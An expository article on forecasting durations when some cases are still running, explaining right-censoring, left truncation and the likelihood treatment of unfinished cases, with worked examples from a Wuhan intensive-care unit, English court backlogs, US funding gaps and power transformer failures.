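# Forecasting durations when some cases are still running: the treatment of right-censored observations

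## What a case that has not finished tells a forecaster

Forecasts of how long something will take are usually based on records of how long similar things took. Statisticians call the analysis of such records survival analysis, and it covers any wait that ends in a definite event. Engineers call much the same methods reliability analysis, and economists call them duration analysis. The records nearly always include two kinds of case. A *finished case* has an observed end, so the forecaster knows its duration. A *running case* had started but not ended when the forecaster collected the data.

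Unfinished cases are common. In *Biased and unbiased estimation of the average length of stay* (2020), Lapidus, Zhou and colleagues followed 59 Covid-19 patients through an intensive care unit in Wuhan. Two months after the first admission, 38 stays had ended and 21 had not. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,061 open cases at the end of March 2026, according to the Bar Council's *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Past Government Shutdowns* (2026), updated on 24 March, gives a start date of 14 February for the lapse in US Homeland Security funding but no end date, because the lapse was still going on.

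### Cut-off dates and right-censoring

The *cut-off date* is the day someone froze the data and noted the age of every running case. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) uses the last day of the quarter and counts an open case's age from the day the Crown Court received it. A running case is *right-censored* at its age on the cut-off date, which means that its final duration lies somewhere to the right of that age on a time axis, but the data do not show where.

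(Two relatives of right-censoring turn up less often in duration records. A left-censored duration is one known only to be shorter than some value, as when an inspector finds a machine already broken on the first visit. An interval-censored duration is one known only to lie between two values, as when the machine worked at the March visit and had failed by the June one. In all three situations the case is at least on the list, whereas truncation keeps some cases off the list altogether.)

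Whether a case is still running depends on the cut-off date as much as on the case. On 24 March 2026 the Homeland Security lapse was 38 full days old, so it was right-censored at 38. It ended on 30 April after 75 full days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). With a cut-off of 30 November 2026, the American record has 23 finished funding gaps since 1976 and none still running. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that day that the government had funding through 11 December.

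Cases that start on different dates reach the cut-off at different ages. The chart below shows ten invented cases, with the cut-off at month 20. An "x" marks an observed end, and a ">" marks a case still running.

```
month  0         5         10        15        20
A      ------------------x
B          ------------------------------------>
C            ----x
D                ----------------------x
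E                  ---------------------------->
F                      ------------x
G                          ------x
H                              ---------------->
I                                ----------x
J                                      -------->
```

Lapidus and colleagues draw the same kind of chart for their 59 patients. To fit a distribution of durations, the forecaster shifts all ten cases' lines to the left until they start at zero. Jiang's lecture slides, *Censored data*, call calendar time "study time" and time on each case's own clock "patient time". The slides also include an example of ten customer-service tickets, five resolved within ten minutes and five recorded only as "10+". Those five running tickets all have the same age, whereas the running cases here have four different ages, because B started in month 2 and J in month 16.

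Sorted by length, the ten cases are these:

| Case | Started in month | State at the cut-off | Duration, or age so far (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 3 | finished | 2 |
| G | 10 | finished | 3 |
| I | 13 | finished | 5 |
| F | 8 | finished | 6 |
| A | 0 | finished | 9 |
| D | 5 | finished | 11 |
| J | 16 | running | 4+ |
| H | 12 | running | 8+ |
| E | 6 | running | 14+ |
| B | 2 | running | 18+ |

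The finished cases add up to 36 months and the running ones to 44. Their sum, 80 months, is the *exposure*, the total time the ten cases were observed. Four of the ten are still running, which is a high but realistic share. In the Wuhan unit, the share was 36% at two months. It can also be much lower. *Estimating lengths-of-stay of hospitalised COVID-19 patients using a non-parametric model* covers 2,453 patients in Galicia, Spain, of whom 311 (13%) were still in hospital when the data ended.

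### What a running case rules out

Case B has been running for 18 months, so it will last at least that long, and it has already outlasted all six finished cases. Case J has been running for 4 months, so it will last at least 4 months, but it has outlasted only C and G. Neither age puts an upper limit on the final duration.

The American shutdowns show the same difference between new and long-running cases. Treisman (2025), in *When will the government reopen?*, wrote on the first day of the October 2025 shutdown that its length was unclear, and the time elapsed by then ruled out almost no possible durations. It lasted 42 full days. The Homeland Security lapse was more informative at 38 days, because it had already outlasted 21 of the 22 funding gaps that had finished by then.

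A forecaster can also learn about other cases from one that has been running for a long time. Of the Crown Court cases open at the end of March 2026, 22,124 had been open for a year or longer, according to Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal*. That number would be very hard to explain if such cases almost always finished within six months. Running cases are therefore evidence about the whole distribution of durations, and stating how strong that evidence is requires some notation.

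### Survival function, density and hazard

Three functions describe a distribution of durations, and each can be derived from the other two. The 23 finished funding gaps in the Congressional Research Service list are a convenient illustration because none is censored.

The *survival function* is the probability that a case lasts longer than a given time. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level as that time increases. Twelve of the 23 gaps lasted more than three full days, so the observed survival at three days is 12/23, or 52%. Eight lasted more than ten days, so the observed survival at ten days is 8/23, or 35%.

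The *density* is the share of all cases, finished or not, that ended at each duration. Of the 23 gaps, four ended after one full day, three after two and four after three, so the density is high at short durations. Only one gap, or 4% of the total, ended over the next three days.

The *hazard* at a given duration is the rate of ending among cases that have lasted that long. Of the 23 funding gaps, 11 (48%) ended in the first three days. Of the 12 still open after that, only one (8%) ended in the next three days. The hazard therefore dropped sharply after the first few days, perhaps because most of the short gaps of the 1980s fell over a weekend.

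In symbols, let T be the duration of a case, unknown in advance. Then

S(t) = P(T > t)

is the survival function. The density f(t) is the rate at which S falls, so for a short stretch of time Δ the probability that a case ends between t and t + Δ is about f(t) × Δ. The hazard is the same rate for the survivors only:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

*survivalGPU* (2026), a paper on software for survival analysis, defines the hazard directly, as the probability of ending between t and t + Δ given survival to t, divided by Δ, in the limit as Δ shrinks to zero. For durations with a density this is the same quantity. One can also travel in the other direction. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and then

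S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

a relation that *NeuralSurv* (2025), which applies neural networks to survival data, uses to get from hazards to survival probabilities. It means that a forecaster who has a view about the hazard at every age has, whether or not they have worked it out, a view about the whole distribution.

### The simplest case: a constant hazard

Suppose the hazard is the same at every age. The durations then follow the *exponential distribution*, which has a single parameter, the mean duration m:

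S(t) = exp(−t/m), f(t) = (1/m) exp(−t/m), h(t) = 1/m.

If the mean is 10 months (a round number for illustration, not fitted to the table), the hazard is 0.1 per month, so roughly one open case in ten ends each month. Half of all cases end within 6.9 months (10 times the natural logarithm of 2), and 37% last longer than the mean.

Under this distribution, a case's age makes no difference to the time it has left. The probability that a case of age a lasts another s months is S(a + s)/S(a), and with a constant hazard the a cancels, leaving exp(−s/m), where m is the mean. If m is 10 months, case J at 4 months and case B at 18 months each have a 55% chance of lasting six months more. Case B's 18 months are evidence about m, but once m is fixed, they don't affect how long B has left.

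Real durations often break this rule. The 23 funding gaps have a mean of 12.2 days. An exponential distribution with that mean would have 22% of them ending within three days, but 48% did. The exponential distribution is useful because every calculation with it fits on one line, but a forecaster should check it against the data before relying on it.

### Likelihood

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under a model, treated as a function of the model's parameters with the data held fixed. It is not the probability that a parameter has a certain value, which would also require a judgement of how plausible each value was before seeing the data.

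For a finished case, the observation is "it ended at t", and its likelihood is the density f(t). For a running case, the observation is "it has not ended by its present age", and its likelihood is the survival function at that age. Here are three single cases from the table under three candidate values of the mean, assuming a constant hazard:

| Observation | Mean of 5 months | Mean of 10 months | Mean of 20 months |
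| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F: finished at 6 months, f(6) | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| J: running at 4 months, S(4) | 0.449 | 0.670 | 0.819 |
| B: running at 18 months, S(18) | 0.027 | 0.165 | 0.407 |

The values can be compared only within a row, because f is a rate per month and S is a probability. In the row for F, the likelihood is highest when the mean is 6 months and falls on both sides. In the other two rows, it keeps rising towards 1 as the mean grows. Running cases can therefore be evidence against short means, but only finished cases can be evidence against long ones.

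The rows also put a number on the difference between young and old running cases. Case J is 1.8 times as probable under a mean of 20 months as under a mean of 5. For case B the factor is 15. In general, moving from a mean of m₁ to a longer mean m₂ multiplies the likelihood of a running case by

exp(age × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂)),

so the logarithm of the factor grows in proportion to the age. A case that started yesterday contributes a factor of almost exactly 1, and including it does next to nothing to the estimate.

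The likelihood of the whole table is the product of ten such terms, f for each finished case and S for each running one. This product assumes *independent censoring*, which means that a running case is as likely to end soon as any other case that reached the same age. The assumption is plausible when cases are still running only because of where the cut-off date happened to fall. It fails if, for example, an office drops files from its records because they seem least likely to end soon.

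### Calibration and coverage

A forecast of a duration should be a set of probabilities. Those probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred court cases a 70% chance of ending within a year. If about 70 of them do, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 45 do, the forecasts were too optimistic, even if each one looked sensible on its own.

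*Coverage* applies the same test to intervals and bounds by comparing how often they contain the outcome with their stated probability. Under a constant hazard with a mean duration of 10 months, 10% of cases end before 1.1 months and 10% last beyond 23.0 months, so the interval from 1.1 to 23.0 months should contain 80% of durations. If such intervals contain only 60% of durations, they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

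Running cases complicate this check too. Suppose a forecaster had given that interval for each of the ten cases on the day it started. All six finished durations fall inside it. The four running cases have passed 1.1 months but have not reached 23.0, so each could still end inside the interval or outlast it, and coverage over the ten cases could end up anywhere from 60% to 100%. Case B will either end or pass the upper bound within five months, but case J could take another nineteen.

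## How leaving out running cases distorts a forecast

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the average duration from the ten-case table is 13.3 months, which is the 80 months of exposure divided by the six observed ends. Two tempting shortcuts give lower figures. Dropping the four running cases and averaging the six finished ones gives 36/6 = 6 months. Keeping all ten but treating each running case's current age as its final duration gives 80/10 = 8 months.

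The table alone shows that both shortcuts give averages that are too low. If all four running cases had ended on the cut-off date, the ten durations would average exactly 8 months. None of them ended then, so the final average for these ten cases must be higher than 8 months. The finished-only average is below 8 months.

Entering a running case's age as its duration makes the forecast too low because the age is shorter than the eventual duration. Dropping the running cases also makes the forecast too low. The longer a case takes, the less likely it is to have finished by the cut-off, so long durations are underrepresented among the cases that remain. Suppose cases start evenly over the 20 months before the cut-off. A case that takes 2 months has a 90% chance of having finished by the cut-off, because it only needed to start in the first 18 months, while a case that takes 18 months has a 10%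 chance.

### How large the bias is when starts are steady

With a constant hazard the size of both errors follows from a short calculation. Measure time in mean durations, so that the true mean is 1 and S(t) = exp(−t), and let the starts fall evenly over a window of length w that closes at the cut-off. A case that started u before the cut-off has finished with probability 1 − exp(−u). Averaging this over all u from 0 to w gives the share of cases that have finished:

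p = 1 − (1 − exp(−w))/w.

For the finished-only mean, note that a case of duration t has finished if it started at least t before the cut-off, which is true of a fraction (w − t)/w of the starts. The finished durations therefore have a density proportional to (w − t) × exp(−t) between 0 and w, and nothing beyond w. Their mean, as a fraction of the true one, is

b = 1 − [1 − (1 + w) exp(−w)] / (w × p).

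If the ages of running cases are entered as durations, the average of all the recorded times is p times the true mean. Cases end at a rate of one per mean duration of exposure, so p, the expected number of ends per case, equals the expected exposure per case divided by the true mean. The ten-case table has the same relation by construction, since 60% of the cases have finished and 8 months is 60% of 13.3.

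| Window, in mean durations | Share finished | Finished-only mean, as a share of the true mean | Mean with ages entered as durations, as a share of the true mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 28% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 48% | 57% |
| 5 | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 90% |

Entering running cases at their current ages distorts the forecast slightly less than dropping them, but the difference is small compared with the error itself. Both errors shrink slowly as the window gets longer. For a long window of w mean durations, the mean of the finished cases falls short of the true mean by a fraction of about 1/(w − 1). A forecaster who wants to be within 5% therefore needs records going back about 21 mean durations, or about 21 years for cases that take a year on average.

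(If 13.3 months is the true mean, the ten-case table has a window of 1.5 mean durations. The formulas then predict that 48% of cases have finished and that the finished ones average 5.2 months. The table has 60% and 6 months, which is close for ten cases.)

Collecting more cases over the same window does not reduce the bias. The ratios in the table don't depend on the number of cases, so a thousand cases would give the same wrong mean with a much narrower confidence interval.

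The share of cases that have finished is only a rough guide to how much leaving out the running ones distorts the average. *Survival Analysis*, a programming lesson, simulates 100 patients with a true mean of 20 days and stops observing each one at a random point between day 10 and day 35. About 65% of events fall within the observation period, and the mean of the finished cases should be about 9.4 days, or 47% of the true mean. If start times were evenly spread and the same 65% had finished, it would be about 57% of the true mean. The simulation's figure is lower because no patient is observed past day 35, so durations longer than that never enter the average.

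### From a short mean to a bound that fails

People who plan around a duration usually need an upper bound more than a mean. Suppose a forecaster wants a bound that a case will exceed with probability a, and uses an estimated mean that is b times the true mean m. Solving exp(−t/(b × m)) = a for t gives a bound of b × m × ln(1/a). The true probability of exceeding that bound is exp(−b × ln(1/a)) = a^b, so the bound holds with probability 1 − a^b instead of the intended 1 − a.

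| Window, in mean durations | "90%" bound, finished cases only | "90%" bound, ages entered as durations | "99%" bound, finished cases only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 57% | 73% |
| 2 | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | 87% | 87% | 98% |

Counting the failures makes the last column less reassuring. With a window of five mean durations, 17 cases in a hundred overrun the 90% bound, where ten are expected. Three in a hundred overrun the 99% bound, where one is expected. The stricter the bound, the larger the ratio of actual to expected failures.

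When running cases are left out, two-sided intervals miss mostly because durations exceed the upper limit. If the true mean is 10 months, a correct 80% interval runs from 1.1 to 23.0 months. With a window of two mean durations, an interval based only on finished cases would run from 0.5 to 11.0 months and contain 62% of durations. About 5% of durations would fall below it and 33% above it.

In the ten-case table, the finished-only mean of 6 months gives a 90% bound of 13.8 months. Two of the ten cases, E and B, have already exceeded it, at 14 and 18 months. If the true mean is 13.3 months, that bound holds 65% of the time. The mean of 8 months gives a bound of 18.4 months, which holds 75% of the time under the same assumption. Case B will pass that bound within two weeks unless it ends first. A mean of 13.3 months gives a bound of 30.7 months.

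*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of Covid-19's incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, in early 2020. Without a correction for infections that had not yet produced symptoms, the mean was 3.49 days and a 10-day quarantine appeared to cover 99% of cases. With the correction, the mean was 4.69 days and the same coverage took 14 days. These data were truncated, because people still incubating the disease were missing from them altogether. Charniga and colleagues point out that deleting right-censored cases turns censored data into truncated data and leads to the same underestimate.

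### Growth in new cases

The discussion so far has assumed that cases start at a steady rate. If the number of new cases is growing, a larger share of all cases started recently, and those can only have finished if they were short.

Let the hazard be L and let starts grow at rate r, so that the number of cases starting u before the cut-off is proportional to exp(−ru). The number that started at least t ago is then proportional to exp(−rt). Finished durations therefore have a density proportional to

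L × exp(−Lt) × exp(−rt),

which is another exponential distribution, with hazard L + r and mean 1/(L + r). With a true mean of 10 days, L is 0.1. If starts double every week, r is ln(2)/7, or 0.099, and the finished cases average 1/0.199 = 5.0 days. A 90% bound based on them holds 69% of the time.

Under this kind of growth, the two shortcuts give the same wrong answer. The share of cases that have finished is L/(L + r), and multiplying the true mean by that share gives 1/(L + r) again. A forecaster who tried both might easily take their agreement as confirmation.

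A longer record doesn't remove the distortion while the rate of new starts keeps growing exponentially. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, show that when this rate is steady, or grows only as a power of time, the share of delayed events already observed approaches 100% as the record lengthens. Under exponential growth, the share settles at a fixed lower value. For exponentially distributed delays, that value is 1/(1 + r × mean delay), where r is the growth rate.

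The distortion also depends on how much the durations vary. In one example, Britton and Scalia Tomba consider the time between a person's infection and the infection of the person who passed it on. They assume a gamma distribution with a mean of 15 days and a standard deviation of 8.7, in an outbreak that doubles about every 18 days. Tracing backwards from new infections weights the durations by the same factor exp(−rt), which lowers the apparent mean to 12.6 days. Their 1,000 simulated outbreaks gave sample means close to that. If the durations had been exponential, with the same mean but more very long ones, the apparent mean would have been 9.5 days.

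Leaving out running cases can distort estimates of how cases end, as well as how long they take. Using figures from the West African Ebola epidemic, Britton and Scalia Tomba assume a mean time from symptoms of 9 days to death and 17 days to recovery, with cases doubling every 20 days. Under these assumptions, dividing the deaths so far by all known cases understates the fatality rate by about 24%, because some patients who will die have not died yet. Dividing by only the patients whose outcome is known overstates it by about 5% if the true rate is 70%, because recoveries take longer than deaths.

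(A related habit is to average the cases that ended in the latest month or quarter. With steady starts over a long record that average is sound. When starts are growing it is too low, and when they are shrinking it is too high, since long cases from the busier past are then ending alongside short cases from the quieter present. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias, and they recommend grouping cases by when they started.)

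### The Wuhan intensive-care unit

The Wuhan study tested both approaches on the stays of 59 Covid-19 patients who entered a 31-bed unit during the first wave. Researchers followed the patients through transfers to other hospitals and treated a transfer from one intensive-care unit to another as one continuous stay. When follow-up ended, 99 days after the first admission, only one patient was still in intensive care, so the researchers could compare earlier estimates with the actual length of almost every stay.

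One estimator averaged the lengths of stay of patients who had been discharged or had died by a given date. The other fitted a distribution to the stays of all patients admitted by that date, treating those still in the unit as right-censored. The researchers tried exponential, Weibull and gamma distributions, which fitted about equally well, and reported the results for the gamma.

| Date of estimate | Patients discharged | Mean stay, discharged patients only (95% interval) | Mean stay, censored patients included (95% interval) |
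| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month after first admission | 11 | 10.0 days (6.9–13.1) | 18.0 days (12.2–27.0) |
| Two months | 38 | 13.0 days (10.4–15.6) | 23.1 days (18.1–29.7) |
| 99 days | 58 | 20.2 days (16.2–24.3) | 21.1 days (17.5–25.3) |

Taking the final 21.1 days as the truth, the average for discharged patients was 53% too low after one month, 38% too low after two and 4% too low at the end. The 95% intervals for discharged patients were worse than the averages, because at one and two months they lay entirely below 21.1 days and would have led readers to rule out the right answer with some confidence. The estimates that included censored patients were 15% too low after one month and 9% too high after two, and both intervals contained 21.1 days. These intervals were also about twice as wide, which is reasonable given only 11 and 38 discharges.

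The order of the discharges shows how this happens. Nine of the first ten patients discharged had stayed less than 15 days, and eight of the last ten had stayed more than 30. In all, 14 patients stayed 30 days or longer, and they accounted for eight of the 21 deaths.

The constant-hazard formulas do surprisingly well here. At two months, or 2.8 mean stays, they predict that 67% of patients have left and that the average stay of discharged patients is 59% of the true mean. In the unit, the actual figures were 64% and 62%. At one month, the predicted average is 38% of the true mean and the actual average was 47%, but that figure comes from only 11 discharges.

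Because the result from one small unit could have been due to chance, the researchers also simulated a full 30-bed unit that admits a new patient whenever one leaves. They ran two simulations, one drawing lengths of stay from the 59 real stays and the other from a gamma distribution. In both, the average for discharged patients alone was too low, while the estimate that included censored patients was not.

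An error of this size changes how many beds a hospital plans for. In a steady state, the number of occupied beds equals daily admissions times the mean stay. A unit that admits three patients a day needs about 39 beds if the mean stay is 13.0 days, and about 63 if it is 21.1 days.

### Models trained on running cases the wrong way

A flexible model with many case features makes the same errors as a plain average, but they are harder to see. *Survival and time-to-event*, a tutorial with code, uses an American health survey of 56,253 participants, of whom 8,366 had died by the end of follow-up. It fits a standard regression model to the deaths alone, to predict how many months a person will live. On deaths held back from training, the typical error was 45 months. That score is not good, but it does not reveal the problem with the data.

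For the 47,887 survivors, the model predicted an average time to death of 103 months, but they had already lived an average of 123 months. For 58.5% of them, the predicted time to death was shorter than the time they had already survived. A forecaster can quickly check for this error by comparing each running case's predicted total duration with its current age. In the ten-case table, the mean duration of the finished cases is 6 months, which is less than the current age of three of the four running cases.

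Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test of entering running cases' ages as durations. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, they trained a neural network that turns a case's features, plus random noise, into sampled durations. The naive version treated every censored time as a final duration. The censoring-aware version cut off each sampled duration at the point where observation of the real case had stopped, then compared it with the recorded time.

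In the simulations, each case had two durations to predict and the true distribution was known, so the forecasts could be scored against the complete durations using the energy score. This score is the average distance between durations sampled from the forecast and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. Lower is better, and the true distribution has the lowest expected score.

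| Share of durations censored | True distribution | Naive model | Censoring-aware model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 1.270 | 1.394 | 1.324 |
| 36% | 1.247 | 1.444 | 1.289 |
| 43% | 1.247 | 1.501 | 1.309 |

As censoring increases, the naive model's excess over the true distribution grows from 0.12 to 0.25, while the aware model's stays between 0.04 and 0.06. The three rows also differ in how the censoring arose, so the trend has more than one possible cause, but its direction agrees with the constant-hazard calculation.

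Handling censoring correctly can't provide information about durations longer than any observed. With ten durations per case and no observation beyond five time units, the naive model scored 16.5 and the censoring-aware model 14.3, compared with 9.5 for the true distribution. A more rigid model, which assumed Weibull-shaped durations and used the censored likelihood, did better than both models at 12.4. Past the end of the data, a forecast depends on the assumed shape, and the more rigid shape happened to work better in this experiment.

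Jonkers and colleagues also forecast the onset of acute kidney injury in intensive-care records, where observation ends when the patient leaves the unit. The naive model's energy score was 43.4 and the aware model's was 30.9. Their mean squared errors for the probability of injury within six hours were nearly equal, at 0.023 and 0.022, but at 48 hours they were 0.095 and 0.080. This is weaker evidence than the simulations. The true onset times after discharge are unknown, so the scores cover only the time up to discharge, and the aware model was trained on this same quantity. Patients also leave intensive care partly because they are well, which casts doubt on the assumption of independent censoring.

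In process monitoring, the normal procedure has been to learn only from finished cases. The field uses logs of past business processes to predict, for example, how much longer an open case will take, a task benchmarked in *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods in business process monitoring* (Verenich, Dumas and colleagues, 2018). *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017), which predicts the outcomes of cases, filtered out incomplete cases wherever the logs identified them, to avoid misleading the classifier. That is understandable for a yes-or-no outcome, because an open case doesn't have one yet. But when the aim is to predict durations, leaving out an open case discards a known minimum for its duration, the time it has already run.

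Baskharon, Awad and Di Francescomarino (2021), in *Predicting Remaining Cycle Time from Ongoing Cases*, wrote that all earlier methods learned from complete cases. They were mainly concerned about delay, because a model that needs complete cases can't learn from recent ones until they end, which may take months. They used a survival-analysis method to train a neural network on both complete and incomplete cases, and in many of their tests it was both more accurate and faster to train than an established method.

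### Using only old cohorts

The simplest remedy, which needs no likelihood function, is to keep only the cases that started long enough ago for nearly all of them to have finished.

This works because it selects cases by start date. A case's start date normally has little to do with how long it will last, but whether it has finished depends heavily on its duration. If every case in the cohort started at least c months before the cut-off, the share that lasted longer than t is an unbiased estimate of S(t) for every t up to c. The forecaster can find this share by counting, without assuming a constant hazard or any other shape.

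Even when nearly all cases have finished, dropping the few still running makes the average duration too short. Suppose the hazard is constant and every case started three mean durations before the cut-off. About 95% will have finished, but their average duration will be only 84% of the true mean. If the cases started 4.6 mean durations before the cut-off, about 99% will have finished and the figure rises to 95%. The dropped cases are the longest, so they have a large effect on the mean. It is safer to keep them, record them as lasting longer than their age at the cut-off, and report the median and the 90th percentile, neither of which depends on how much longer they last.

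With c set to 12 months, the rule keeps cases A to F from the ten-case table. Four of them ended within 12 months and two (B and E) did not, which gives a very rough but usable estimate that about a third of cases last longer than that. The average of the four finished cases is 7 months, hardly better than before. A cohort three mean durations old would need to have started 40 months before the cut-off, but the record goes back only 20 months.

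Keeping only older cases discards a smaller share of the data when the record is longer. If cases start at a steady rate over five mean durations, keeping only those at least three mean durations old discards 60% of all cases and 51% of the finished ones. *Survival Analysis* gives the relative error of an estimated rate under a constant hazard as roughly one over the square root of the number of finished cases, so the error grows by about 43%. With a record of ten mean durations, it grows by 14%, which many forecasters would accept for a method they can explain in one sentence.

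In a growing process, the rule discards nearly all cases. If starts double weekly and the mean duration is 10 days, only 5% of cases started at least 30 days ago. Charniga and colleagues note that the bias is minimal once an outbreak is over, because the data then cover the whole epidemic. An epidemiologist can wait until then, but a hospital manager can't. In Wuhan, the average for discharged patients took 99 days to come within 4% of the final figure, and by then all but one of the patients had left intensive care.

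A forecast based only on old cohorts also reflects old conditions. If cases last a year on average and the rule requires cohorts to be at least three mean durations old, the newest case in the forecast started three years ago. The forecast therefore misses any later change in staffing, procedure or the mix of cases, and the rule excludes the running cases that could have revealed it.

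## Building the table of cases

Forecasters who can't wait for old cohorts to finish need a table that includes running cases as well as finished ones, like the one for cases A to J. Building it takes six steps.

1. Define the start as an event that somebody records on the day it happens, such as a court receiving a case.
2. Define the end in the same way, and use one definition for every case.
3. Fix a cut-off date, far enough back for news of any earlier end to have arrived.
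4. List every case that started before the cut-off. Admission forms or applications are a safer source than closing reports, because running cases don't have closing reports yet.
5. Mark each case as finished or running on the cut-off date, and record its duration or its age. A case that ended the day after the cut-off counts as running.
6. Work out how each case came to be on the list, and whether a shorter or longer duration would have kept it off.

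### Vague start and end dates

Suppose the ten cases are insurance claims, and a claim ends when the insurer reaches a decision. The estimated mean is then 13.3 months. Now suppose the forecaster counts the payment as the end instead, and payment always comes three months after the decision. Case I is then still running at the cut-off, because its payment isn't due until month 21. The exposure rises from 80 months to 97, the number of ends falls from six to five, and the estimate becomes 19.4 months. Moving the end by three months has moved the estimate by six. (Part of the jump comes from assuming a constant hazard, which fits badly when every case includes a fixed wait.)

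Recording start dates late lowers the estimate. If the insurer logs every claim a month after it arrives, each of the ten cases loses a month, so the total exposure falls to 70 months and the estimate to 11.7 months.

Errors can be much larger when nobody recorded the start and the forecaster substitutes another event. In *The Use of Time to Pregnancy for Estimating and Monitoring Human Fecundity*, Keiding, Ali and colleagues (2020) used surveys of couples who had not yet conceived to estimate how long conception takes. A French survey had recorded when the attempt began, and the estimated median was 5.4 months, with 24% of couples not pregnant after a year. General household surveys in eight low- and middle-income countries had not recorded this, so the researchers counted from the day the couple moved in together. For Colombia in 2009, this gave an estimated median of about 34 months, with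 80% not pregnant after a year. Those figures are not believable, probably because many couples had used contraception after moving in, and the surveys recorded only whether they were using it at the time of the interview.

Even a correct calendar date leaves the time of an event uncertain by up to a day, which matters when durations are short. In NFIDD's teaching slides, *Introduction to biases in epidemiological delays*, a person is infected on day 1 and develops symptoms on day 3, so the time between the two events could be anything from just over one day to just under three. A duration known only to lie between two limits is interval-censored. Its likelihood term is the probability of ending between those limits, F(upper) − F(lower), where F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the probability of ending by t.

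That formula takes the start as exact. epiforecasts' *Understanding delay distributions in EpiNow2*, the documentation of a software package for epidemics, warns against the common shortcut of treating every start as if it happened at the beginning of its day. With a constant hazard and a mean delay of two days, the shortcut implies that 39% of cases end on the calendar day they started. If starts are spread evenly over the day, the correct figure is 21%. Charniga and colleagues recommend treating the start and end dates as intervals and advise against replacing an interval with its midpoint.

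Slow reporting can also leave a finished case marked as running. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, used English records of Covid-19 deaths as they stood on 9 April 2020. Because only about 80% of deaths were reported within four days, they set their cut-off at 5 April and left out deaths after that date.

An insurer who can't wait for reports has a harder problem. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, consider policies on which no accident has been reported. Either there has been no accident, or there has been one and the report is still to come. For a policy that started y months ago, the likelihood term therefore adds the two probabilities:

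S₁(y) + ∫₀ʸ f₁(t) S₂(y − t) dt,

where f₁ and S₁ describe the time until an accident and S₂ the time from the accident to its report. The insurer has every policy on its books, so no case is missing from this table, and only the mark is uncertain.

### Cases already under way when records began

Many offices start recording a process after it is under way. They can list the cases still running at that point, but they usually know nothing about cases that have already ended. This is called *left truncation*. A case that started before the records is listed only if it lasted until they began, so the early cases on the list are unusually long.

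The correction is to compare each of these cases only with others that could have been on the list. A case that was already *a* months old when records began is on the list only because it lasted longer than *a* months, which has probability S(a). Its likelihood term is therefore f(t)/S(a) if it finished at age *t*, and S(age)/S(a) if it is still running.

Suppose the records of the ten cases began in month 7. Case C, which ran from month 3 to month 5, has disappeared without trace. Four cases were already under way:

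| Case | Age when records began (months) | Likelihood term | Exposure that counts (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | f(9)/S(7) | 2 |
| B | 5 | S(18)/S(5) | 13 |
| D | 2 | f(11)/S(2) | 9 |
| E | 1 | S(14)/S(1) | 13 |

The other five cases started later and keep their ordinary terms. With a constant hazard, dividing by S(a) removes the first a months. For case A, f(9)/S(7) = (1/m) × exp(−2/m), which is the term for a case that finished after two months. The exposure is 37 months for the four early cases and 26 for the rest, and five cases finished, so the estimate is 63/5 = 12.6 months.

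A forecaster who overlooked the truncation would divide the full 78 months by five and get 15.6. That total wrongly includes months in which a case's end could not have been observed, because a case that ended then would not be on the list. The corrected figure still differs from the complete table's 13.3 months because it omits case C and 15 months of early exposure, but that difference is due to chance and could have been in either direction.

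Medical researchers call this delayed entry. In *Weight at Birth and Subsequent Fecundability*, a woman who had been trying to conceive for eight menstrual cycles when she enrolled contributed data only from the ninth cycle onward. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) describes the equivalent for estimates that assume no particular shape. At each age, the standard estimator counts as at risk only people who had joined the study by then and had not yet had the event, so it excludes anyone who fell ill before joining.

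### The power transformers

Left truncation and right-censoring often occur in the same table. *Prediction of Remaining Life of Power Transformers* (Hong, Meeker and McCalley, 2009) estimates how long an American energy company's high-voltage transformers would last. The company began keeping careful records in 1980, and the data end in March 2008. Of the 710 transformers in the table, 62 had failed and 648 were still in service. The company had installed 441 of the 710 before 1980, some as early as the 1930s, but had no information about transformers that had failed before 1980.

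Each transformer therefore contributes one of four terms to the likelihood, where a is its age at the start of 1980:

| | Installed after records began | Installed before records began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed at age t | f(t) | f(t)/S(a) |
| Still in service in March 2008 | S(age) | S(age)/S(a) |

For a transformer installed in 1950 and still in service, the likelihood term is roughly S(58)/S(30). It gives evidence about transformer survival between ages 30 and 58, but none about the first 30 years.

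Hong and colleagues split the fleet at 1987 and fitted a separate Weibull distribution to each group, because the company's engineers said that old transformers had been overengineered, whereas competition had since pushed manufacturers towards cheaper and weaker designs. In a Weibull distribution, a shape parameter above 1 means that the hazard rises with age. The shape was about 2 for the old designs and about 5 for the new, so doubling a transformer's age roughly doubles the hazard for an old design and multiplies it by roughly 16 for a new one.

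Seven transformers had failed within five years of installation. When the researchers included these as ordinary failures, the hazard came out roughly constant, which contradicted what engineers know about the main cause of failure, the slow decay of paper insulation. The researchers believed that the seven had manufacturing defects, so they entered each one as right-censored at the age when it failed. They wanted to predict failures among the surviving units, and reasoned that no defective ones were likely to be left. That is reasonable for a fleet that has been in service for years, but the same fit would be too optimistic about a new transformer, which could still be defective.

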